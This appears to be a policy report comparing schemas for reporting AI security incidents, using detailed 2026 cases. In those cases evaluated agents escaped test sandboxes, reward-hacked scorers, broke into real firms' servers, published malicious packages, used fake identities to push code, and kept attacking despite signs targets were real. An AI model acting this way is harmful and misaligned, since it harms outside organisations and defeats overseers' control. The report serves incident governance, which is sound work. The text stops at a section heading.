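# Common technical schemas for reporting and comparing AI developers' security incidents

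## What an incident reporting schema is and what comparison requires

An incident reporting schema is a fixed list of fields for describing something that went wrong, with rules on what each field may contain and which fields are required. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. AI developers, the companies that train AI models, have no equivalent system for security incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry and found no security reporting standard for AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions with software tools.

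The gap became a practical problem in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to outside organisations' systems, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that each company decided for itself how, when and what to report. A regulator can compare such reports only if each term means the same thing in all of them.

### A five-field record

Suppose a regulator wants five facts about every incident.

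| Field | What may go in it | Status | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company name from an official register | Required | Company A |
| Date detected | A date, written year-month-day | Required | 2026-03-14 |
| Role of the AI system | One or more of: target, tool, source | Required | source |
| Outcome | One of: near miss, data read, data altered, service interrupted | Required | data read |
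| Description | Free text | Optional | An agent in a test run logged in to an outside firm's file server. |

The description is free text, so the reporter can write anything, while the outcome is an enumerated value, which the reporter picks from a closed list. A regulator can count the outcomes in a thousand records at once, but someone has to interpret the descriptions one by one before counting anything in them.

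Designers of existing forms have struck this balance differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Commission's template has open questions such as "What is the likely cause?", while the framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has categories such as human error and intentional misuse. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports. Closed lists, however, become outdated. If a list of AI technologies predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other", and each revision of the list makes new figures harder to compare with old ones.

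Requiring a field can produce false answers, because the developer may not know the outcome in the first hours after an incident, and a reporter who has to enter something may guess. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposed collection of agent failures, addresses this by making certain fields mandatory but marking a value as missing where the evidence does not support one. Another solution is to require some fields only in later reports. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published a guide to its reporting platform that lists the fields a company must complete in the 24-hour warning, the 72-hour notification and the final report.

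The record also has to be machine-readable, so that software can process it without a person's help. In JSON, a common text format for labelled values, the sample entries look like this:

```
{
  "developer": "Company A",
  "date_detected": "2026-03-14",
  "role": ["source"],
  "outcome": "data read",
  "description": "An agent in a test run logged in to an outside firm's file server."
}
```

A program can check this record against the schema and reject it if the date is absent or if the outcome reads "minor".

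The European standards body ETSI published a full-size counterpart, the *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container*, in 2026. It has 30 fields, eight of them required. The developer's name is optional, so a valid record need not show whose system it concerns. The severity list has values for hazards and incidents but none for near misses. ETSI also printed the schema in JSON, but commas are missing in several places, so a program could not load it as printed. The written specification lets reporters add their own answers to most of the lists, but the JSON version does not, so two companies could follow the same standard and produce records that do not match.

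### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A security incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data, as when an outsider reads the data, alters them, or stops the system from working. The EU's main cybersecurity law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, adds authenticity to the list. It also defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but "was successfully prevented from materialising" or did not materialise (as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 6 Definitions*).

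A firm that leaves a file server on the internet with its factory password has a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. If an intruder tries the password but a second login check stops them, the firm has had a near miss. Without that check, the intruder would have read the customer files, which would have been a security incident. The attack path is the ordered series of stages from first access to final effect. In this example, the stages are logging in, searching the folders and copying the files.

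Definitions of "hazard" differ. Wei and Heim define a hazard as a condition of the system, such as the factory password, and count near misses as incidents. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) follows the OECD in calling an event that leads to harm an incident and an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard. If the intruder had been an AI agent, the blocked login would be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition and a hazard under ETSI's. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting a third definition. Garris, the project's editor, writes in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that it covers any event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", including near misses.

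Agents add a difficulty that did not arise with older security forms. A conventional AI system often completes its task in one exchange, whereas an agent works towards a goal over many steps and decides along the way which tools to use. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that a report has to cover the whole sequence, including the messages, the reasoning, the tool calls and whatever the agent read from or wrote to its memory. A transcript is the stored record of a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool use in one run. Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to protect such records against tampering, since a compromised agent might alter its own logs.

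### Target, tool or source

An AI system can be the target of an attack, a human attacker's tool, or the source of its own unauthorised actions. Several groups have arrived at roughly this division. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a May 2026 workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, separates attacks on AI ("AI as the object") from harm through misuse or malfunction ("AI as the subject"). Separating misuse from malfunction gives the three roles. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), presented at the same workshop, makes the three-way division directly, based on eight years of cataloguing AI incidents. Black Hills Information Security (2026), which trains security staff, teaches a similar set under the names target, threat actor use and internally generated.

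Examples of the AI system as target include model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Raunak and Cihon's example of the AI system as tool is a state that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. Fischer and Presta describe a case of the AI system as source, in which OpenAI agents escaped their closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. This kind of event is so new that the NIST slides do not include it. Their examples of malfunction are hallucinations, reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not intend), sycophancy and operational failures in settings such as critical infrastructure.

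The roles can also overlap. An attacker who uses prompt injection to turn one company's agent against another company has made the agent both target and tool. McGregor also argues that misuse of a hosted model is itself a security incident whenever the model was not supposed to serve the request. If a schema allows only one role, the reporter would have to leave out part of what happened.

A form designed for one role works badly for the others. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a flaw in a system and an operator who suffers the harm. Someone reporting the Hugging Face break-in on such a form would have no human attacker to name, and OpenAI, which operated the agents, was not the victim. The form would also have no place for the agents' task, their permissions or the point at which they exceeded those permissions.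 Even the proposal by Pustozerova and colleagues focuses on agents that somebody has attacked, and they suggest only that their way of describing an agent could also be used when the AI caused the incident.

General AI forms have the opposite problem, because they omit information about attacks. ETSI lists the ways in which an AI system may relate to an incident, including direct cause, contributing factor and human error, but the list has no value for a system that was itself the target. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives another example. If people alter their features so that a home security camera fails to detect them, the response depends on how easily others could do the same and how widely the method is known, and the OECD's framework covers neither. According to the article, adding attack fields to every form would not solve the problem, because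 a report on a rights violation or a robot injury often has no attack to document.

### What a report is for

A warning to a victim organisation, meaning one whose systems or data an intruder accessed, altered or disrupted, has to be quick. It can be rough and needs no categories, as long as the victim learns what the intruder reached and how to shut the intruder out. Engineers fixing the cause need much more detail, down to the transcript. An enforcement authority needs evidence that a particular event meets a legal definition. A regulator comparing developers needs every company to have counted the same things in the same way, which hardly matters for the other purposes.

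These purposes can also conflict. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because a company that expects a fine has reason not to volunteer its mistakes. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its contribution to the NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished ongoing sharing of safety knowledge from formally notifying an authority. It warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

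Comparison is the most demanding use of incident reports. Suppose that in one quarter, each of two developers has agents that break into one outside firm's server and fail at a login check on nine others. Company A applies ETSI's definition, treats the break-in as harm to property and reports one incident. Company B applies the ISO draft and reports ten. The outside firm can get its warning in either case. Engineers can learn from both companies' reports, and more from B's. A court would examine the break-in whatever the totals were. But ranking the companies by their totals would make B look ten times worse than A, only because B reported more fully.

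A shared definition would remove that error but leave others. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during one test run by an outside laboratory, which could be counted as one incident or three. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's open problems. They also point out that the Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but no formal definition of it. One developer could enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped, and a table of average durations would then mix two quantities.

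Comparing incident totals also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. McGregor uses the example of self-driving cars, whose safety record makes sense only per mile travelled. For agents, exposure might be the number of runs, and ten incidents in ten thousand runs would be a far worse record than ten in a million. Much of this groundwork is still to be done. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists common frameworks for near misses and datasets built for comparative analysis among its suggested projects.

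### The authorities and the rival proposals

In the EU, ENISA provides the platform on which manufacturers report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in their digital products (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). National incident response teams (CSIRTs) receive these reports first and pass them on to their counterparts in other member states where the product is available. The AI Office, a body of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and receives developers' reports of serious incidents. ENISA has not announced a programme for comparing AI developers.

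There are four proposals for recording AI security incidents. The OECD, ETSI and ISO are working towards one general form for all AI incidents; the ISO draft, due in October 2027, has 36 data elements so far. Some security researchers want a separate record for security and agent incidents, which *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) argued for early on. A third option is to extend the EU's existing cybersecurity forms, for which member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed common templates in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The fourth relies less on a form than on confidential exchange between companies and on independent investigation.

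Disputes over these schemas concern how to record the attack path, the damage to the victim, and whether an agent or a human initiated an action. They also concern which incidents developers must report by law and whether figures from different developers are comparable at all.

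## The 2026 incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and others compared

OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators all published accounts of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. In the following weeks, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported incidents of their own. The reports differ in the dates they give, what they count and how they describe the damage.

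### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and agents that were stuck looked for other ways to score. They began exchanging messages on an improvised board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved 198. On 8 July they reached the internet, and over the next days they found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online.

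OpenAI's event table lists the stages of the intrusion to the minute, in UTC. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential data to the agents. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several groups of servers, and by 13 July they had copied private source code. In all, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took production credentials and some private data. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live services.

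Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 and broke into a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing provider. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

Hugging Face published the first report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's first public statement. Hugging Face had determined that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model was involved, so it could not have filled in a field for the developer. It reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. Its log analysis covered more than 17,000 events. Later in July it published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). *More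 on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that report's figures of about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also found that some transcripts were not fully reliable records of what the agents had done.

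Redwood Research's page on the incident carries the same report by Wijk and colleagues, so it is not a separate investigation. The remaining accounts also overlap, because OpenAI helped with Hugging Face's report and used the outside investigators' findings in its own. A regulator could not treat agreement among the accounts as independent confirmation.

### Dates and causes in the Hugging Face accounts

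The accounts nevertheless differ on when the incident began. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, so Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives a length of roughly four and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI also found that agents in other test and training runs had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, though it has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July intrusion. Depending on which event counts as the start, a duration field could hold about two days, four and a half days or two months.

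The discovery date is just as uncertain. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June about agents' activity inside its research environment, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident. A third alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

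The discovery date is 19 or 20 July if the record covers only the Hugging Face intrusion, because the first two alerts came before the agents had broken in. A record of the whole chain of events could reasonably use 27 June, which would mean OpenAI took 23 days to tell the victim, rather than one day or none.

The accounts also differ somewhat on the cause. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. "Reward hacking" would cover both explanations, but with a longer list of causes the two records would disagree, even though they describe the same agents.

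### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the results of the first search. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

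All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied them. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". It is the largest search that any developer has described, but Anthropic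 did not say how many lesser events, such as near misses, it found.

The most serious harm in the July report involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company in four runs. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An overview in its later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. On a form that listed "data read" and "data altered" as outcomes, the July entry would have been incomplete because it would have left out the deletions.

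Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. Anthropic counts one victim organisation, but under a schema based on the number of systems that ran the malicious code, the count would be 15.

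In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely and considers it no more severe than the others.

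Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning faults in the model's own conduct, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In the later assessment, researchers tested that belief by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions during the PyPI incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

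Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its July finding would have been recorded as a configuration error, and its later finding as a fault in the model. A regulator that compared Anthropic's first report with another company's final report would be comparing reports from different stages of investigation.

### AISI, Google and the cases that others disclosed

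AISI tests models for the British government. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in its 35.

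In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. It found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's assessment omits this incident, so a count based only on Anthropic's reports would miss the best-documented case of a Claude model targeting real people.

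Google's incidents happened in May, but the company confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems during one of Irregular's exercises. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Each time, it stopped once it recognised that the company was real. It reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

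Google had not disclosed the break-ins because it saw them as "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, according to press accounts collected in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents but published them anyway. The number of publicly known incidents therefore depends partly on what each company thinks deserves a report.

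Irregular says that its incidents with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that they were therefore more a problem with one supplier's test environment than a case of four companies losing control of their models. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it does not explain why some then stopped and others carried on. Constantin also dates all the incidents to May, whereas Anthropic dates its earliest to January. A regulator would need a way to link the four companies' reports, or it could count one fault four times.

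The public learned of two other incidents from sources other than the developer. On 11 May, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a registry for Ruby software. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the packages to OpenAI's internal agents, based only on public evidence, mainly the packages themselves. The agents tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers do not know whether they succeeded. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 packages over the month.

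In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the attribution convincing mainly because the packages resemble the work of agents that OpenAI confirmed were its own in another case. He adds that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack. If so, OpenAI had either missed the attack in its logs or decided not to tell RubyGems, and a field for the discovery date would show which of these happened.

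In the other case, the Australian government revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The access took place on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patient records. The prime minister was slightly more guarded, saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

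### The reports side by side

The table sets the three detailed reports beside what Google confirmed to the press.

| Field | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Anthropic (four incidents) | AISI | Google (from Sabin) | Can the cells be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery date | 19 July (alert) or 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | 28 July | Not stated | Partly. Alerts exposed the OpenAI and AISI cases, but Anthropic searched old transcripts. |
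| Delay from discovery to telling the victim | One day or none | Three days for two victims, longer for a third, no date for the fourth incident | No date, but GitHub heard before publication | Not stated | No. Two of the four give no usable dates. |
| Attack path | Event table, to the minute | Full narrative for three incidents, little on the fourth | Four groups of behaviour | A sentence or two | No. A short account may hide stages that a long one lists. |
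| Damage | 41 servers, four code repositories, credentials, private data | Data copied and deleted, 15 systems running a malicious package, further break-ins | No real-world harm found | No data retrieved, according to Kerns | No. The units differ, and so does the depth of each search. |
| Human role | Staff set the tasks and let a run continue after an alert in June | Staff set the tasks, and a misunderstanding left internet access open | Staff allowed internet access, and a maintainer refused the code | Irregular left internet access open by mistake | No. Setting a task, making an error and stopping an attack are different roles. |
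| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed internal model | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | "Gemini", with no version | Only where the report names a version. |
| Safeguards in force | No production cyber safeguards, system prompts or automatic review | Safety training, but no classifiers or live monitoring | Cyber classifiers off | Not stated | Partly. Each report lists different safeguards. |

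Notification delays can mislead when they are measured from different events. Anthropic told its first victims three days after discovering the incidents, while OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare case 84 days after the access itself. Anthropic's July report dates the earliest of its first three incidents to April, so its notice on 27 July came at least 88 days after that break-in, a longer delay than OpenAI's in the Medicare case. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave notice nine days after the first loss of data, by which time Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself.

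"Action" is an equally unreliable unit. Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions includes every attacker command it could recover. Anthropic numbers the steps in Mythos 5's PyPI run up to 1,881, including harmless ones. AISI's count of 19 covers only the distinct acts that went beyond the test's limits, and AISI stresses that these were not 19 separate incidents. Much of the more than 900-fold difference between the Hugging Face and AISI figures comes from the counting method.

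The reliability of a "no harm found" entry depends on how thoroughly someone has looked. AISI reviewed all 122 runs before concluding this, while Hugging Face published its first disclosure when it was still checking whether customer data was affected. Nobody outside OpenAI has the transcripts that might settle the question for the RubyGems keys. A form with a single value for "none" would record a finished search, an unfinished one and no search at all as the same result.

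The attack paths also started differently. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment before they could reach anyone else. Anthropic's and Google's models found an internet connection that should not have been there, and AISI had deliberately given its agents one. If a schema had a yes-or-no field for whether the model escaped, the answer would clearly be yes for OpenAI and no for AISI. Anthropic could defend either answer, because its models left the intended exercise but did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet.

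The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests all ran without the usual safeguards, so a yes-or-no field would record them identically. It would not capture how the two companies' claims about what those safeguards would have done differ. OpenAI ran a new test and found that its production setup can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. Anthropic checked its classifiers against its first three incidents and found that those shipped with Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three. These results can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's figure describes how often a model misbehaves, while Anthropic's result describes whether a filter catches the misbehaviour.

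## The case for one general form for all AI incidents

The organisations that reported the 2026 break-ins each chose their own format. Supporters of a general form want everyone to describe AI incidents in the same basic terms, whether a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian or an agent has broken into a server. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out such a form for the OECD, with 29 fields. In March 2026, ETSI turned it into the AICIE standard.

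### The argument for a single form

Databases that were developed separately are hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared two public ones, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. Only five of the 26 public fields in their proposed schema existed in both databases: the incident's ID, title and date, and the system's developer and deployer. The two databases also differed in what they counted as an incident. AIAAIC included smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which Agarwal and Nene would leave out because no AI application caused it. In September 2024 AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 759, but the difference means very little because their contents vary so much.

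McGregor counts more than 100 bodies that collect related data, from vulnerability databases to consumer safety organisations. If they all used the same core fields, a researcher could search them all for one company's product or one type of harm. Perset and colleagues want countries to agree on the fields before they set up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly. BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which reproduces the proposal for an ISO version, adds that a different form in each country would complicate compliance for international businesses.

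A general form also lets people report an event without classifying it first. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it knew roughly what the intruder had taken but not whose model was responsible. A form for malfunctions would have required details that only OpenAI had. Anyone who knows about an incident, including victims, users and public bodies, can fill in the OECD form, and only seven of its 29 fields are mandatory. One report can also cover several types of harm. For example, it could list the OpenAI agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal as a harm to the public interest and a possible harm to privacy rights.

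A shared vocabulary has been harder to achieve. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, months after the OECD published its form. Even the ISO draft, which was developed directly from the OECD's work, treats near misses differently.

The OECD's form covers harm in some detail but hardly covers attacks, probably because none of the four sources used to choose its fields is a cybersecurity reporting system. Perset and colleagues began with 88 candidate fields from the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its AI incident monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

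### How AICIE works

AICIE separates finding incident data from describing incidents, and the first part of the standard covers finding the data. For example, a national agency that wants others to know about its database of AI incidents publishes a short resource record. The record has five required entries: the version of the standard, the type of resource (here, "repository"), the resource's name, its address and a contact. The agency can add two optional entries, one on who may have access and one for notes.

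Anyone can collect such records into a directory, and a directory can list other directories, so copies can spread between servers without a central operator. ETSI took this design from Global CVE, a decentralised system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities. The design lets the agency take part without handing over its data or rebuilding its database.

The second part, the Common Container, describes a single incident. It takes the OECD's 29 fields, seven of them required, and adds a required field for the version of the standard, making 30 fields in total, eight of them required. The table shows how Hugging Face could have filled in the required fields on 16 July, the day of its first disclosure.

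| Required field | What may go in it | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Three numbers | 1.0.0 |
| Title | Free text | Intrusion by an autonomous agent system |
| Description | Free text | An agent system reached internal datasets and credentials. |
| System relationship | One or more listed values, or free text | direct cause |
| Submitter | Name and contact details, with a listed affiliation | Hugging Face, affected stakeholder |
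| Supporting material | Preferably a link | Link to the public disclosure |
| Severity | One or more listed values, or free text | incident |
| Harm type | One or more listed values, or free text | economic/property |

The system relationship list has six values. Three describe a direct role for the AI system: direct cause, contributing factor and failure to act. The others are human error, omission of a legal obligation, and a single value that covers both overreliance and intentional misuse. A doctor accepting an AI tool's wrong advice therefore falls into the same category as someone using facial recognition to spy on people. Both examples come from the OECD's explanation of the list.

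For harm type, the reporter can choose from physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest, critical infrastructure, and human or fundamental rights. The OECD combines public interest and critical infrastructure into one value, but ETSI separates them, so a program that converts OECD records to AICIE would have to guess which one the reporter meant.

The optional fields include the affected parties, the industry, the system's task and the action taken afterwards. Another records the system's autonomy on a four-step scale, from only supporting a human to acting with the human "out of the loop".

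### Comparing developers with AICIE records

Hugging Face's sample record is valid without a developer, a product or a date. Leaving these out is reasonable for a victim, but a record from OpenAI itself would also be valid without them. A regulator could then count incidents without knowing which model version each one involved or what year it happened.

A conditional rule would solve this by making the three fields mandatory when the submitter is the developer and optional otherwise. ETSI wrote the machine-readable version in JSON Schema, which supports such conditions. Perset and colleagues expect some reporting systems to make more fields mandatory, so the change would fit the OECD's design.

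The closed lists barely distinguish the 2026 cases from one another. OpenAI's record for the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's for the Opus 4.7 incident could both contain "direct cause", "incident" and "economic/property", although OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 servers and Anthropic's model deleted a company's records. The list for quantifying harm consists of categories such as "economic losses" and "injury", with no separate place for an amount. The OECD's list includes the number of affected stakeholders, but AICIE replaces that value with the word "quantification".

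The severity list has a similar fault. It reads "serious hazard", "hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and then "incident" again, where the OECD list has "disaster". This looks accidental, because the first part of the standard still defines an AI disaster. Another problem is that ETSI's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If an agent copied the same personal data from a French company and an Australian one, the first case might be a serious incident and the second an ordinary one.

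Cases without harm also fit badly. AISI found that its agents' unsanctioned actions had caused no real-world harm, but harm type is a required field with no "none" option. AISI would have to enter "none" as free text or select a harm that didn't occur.

The autonomy field records the system's maximum level of autonomy, not the level of each action. The agents in all the 2026 tests would probably get the highest value, so a regulator couldn't use the field to determine which steps a person had asked for.

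The form also has no field for the attack path. OpenAI's minute-by-minute table of the Hugging Face intrusion would have to go into one of three free-text fields, for the description, additional information or, optionally, steps to reproduce the incident. A program could not easily compare OpenAI's stages with Anthropic's in that format. The only date field is for the first known occurrence, and Hugging Face and OpenAI already give different dates for it. There is no field for when either company discovered the incident or when OpenAI told the victim.

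The machine-readable version has other errors besides the missing commas. Two lists lack a closing quotation mark, and several fields have the wrong description. The required field for supporting material, for instance, has the description of the developer field. Even with the punctuation fixed, the submitter field would accept only an affiliation such as "affected stakeholder" and would reject Hugging Face's name and address. A program would also reject a report that gave both "direct cause" and "human error", although the written specification allows this combination and it would suit Anthropic's incidents well. ETSI could correct these drafting errors quickly, but until it does, each company would have to write its own corrected version, and the corrections might differ.

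### Two other general proposals

Two proposals from January 2025 cover some of what AICIE leaves out. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the components that a mandatory reporting system should collect. It draws on AI databases and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Agarwal and Nene's schema has 30 fields, four of which hold the submitter's details and are hidden from the public.

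| Field | OECD and AICIE | Dixon and Frase | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | None | None | Yes |
| Developer | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | Optional | In an attached model card | Yes |
| Dates | First known occurrence, optional | Start and end | Date of the incident |
| Near miss | Falls under "hazard" | Separate value | None |
| Cause | The system's relationship to the incident | Technical factors and other factors | Yes |
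| Safeguards in force | None | Yes | None |
| Attack path | None | None | None |

Dixon and Frase's components are the best of these for comparing developers. Their field for existing safeguards would have shown that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests all ran without the usual protections. Their separate value for near misses would suit AISI's case, in which a human maintainer refused the malicious code. Dixon and Frase leave hazards, such as an unsafe configuration that has not yet led to an event, to voluntary reporting because they fear that too many minor reports would overwhelm a mandatory system.

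Dixon and Frase also break severity down into seven factors, including how long the harm lasted, how many were affected and whether the damage is reversible. This is more informative than a single word, but they do not fix the units, so the number affected in Anthropic's PyPI incident could be either one or 15. They also leave the answer formats to each regulator, so one might use a multiple-choice list and another free text. Their proposal is a list of topics for a schema that still has to be written.

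Agarwal and Nene add an incident ID, which is simple but useful because it lets later reports refer to the same event. Their schema also has separate fields for the cause and the application's version, which neither of the databases they compared had. But they do not say which fields should be mandatory, and they describe most fields in a single sentence each.

The schema comes with closed lists for critical digital infrastructure such as telecoms and energy networks. The lists include "security breach" as an incident type, but the severity scale covers only disruption, from nationwide outages to brief slowdowns. A reporter could therefore classify the theft of credentials from a server that kept running but could not rate its severity. The lists suit a telecoms regulator that cares mainly about keeping networks up, and they show how quickly a supposedly general schema comes to reflect the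 priorities of the sector that wrote it.

None of these proposals has a field for the date of discovery, the date the developer told the victim, or exposure, meaning the number of agent runs. Dixon and Frase's "exposed population size" is the number of people or organisations harmed, not the number of runs.

### Specialised containers

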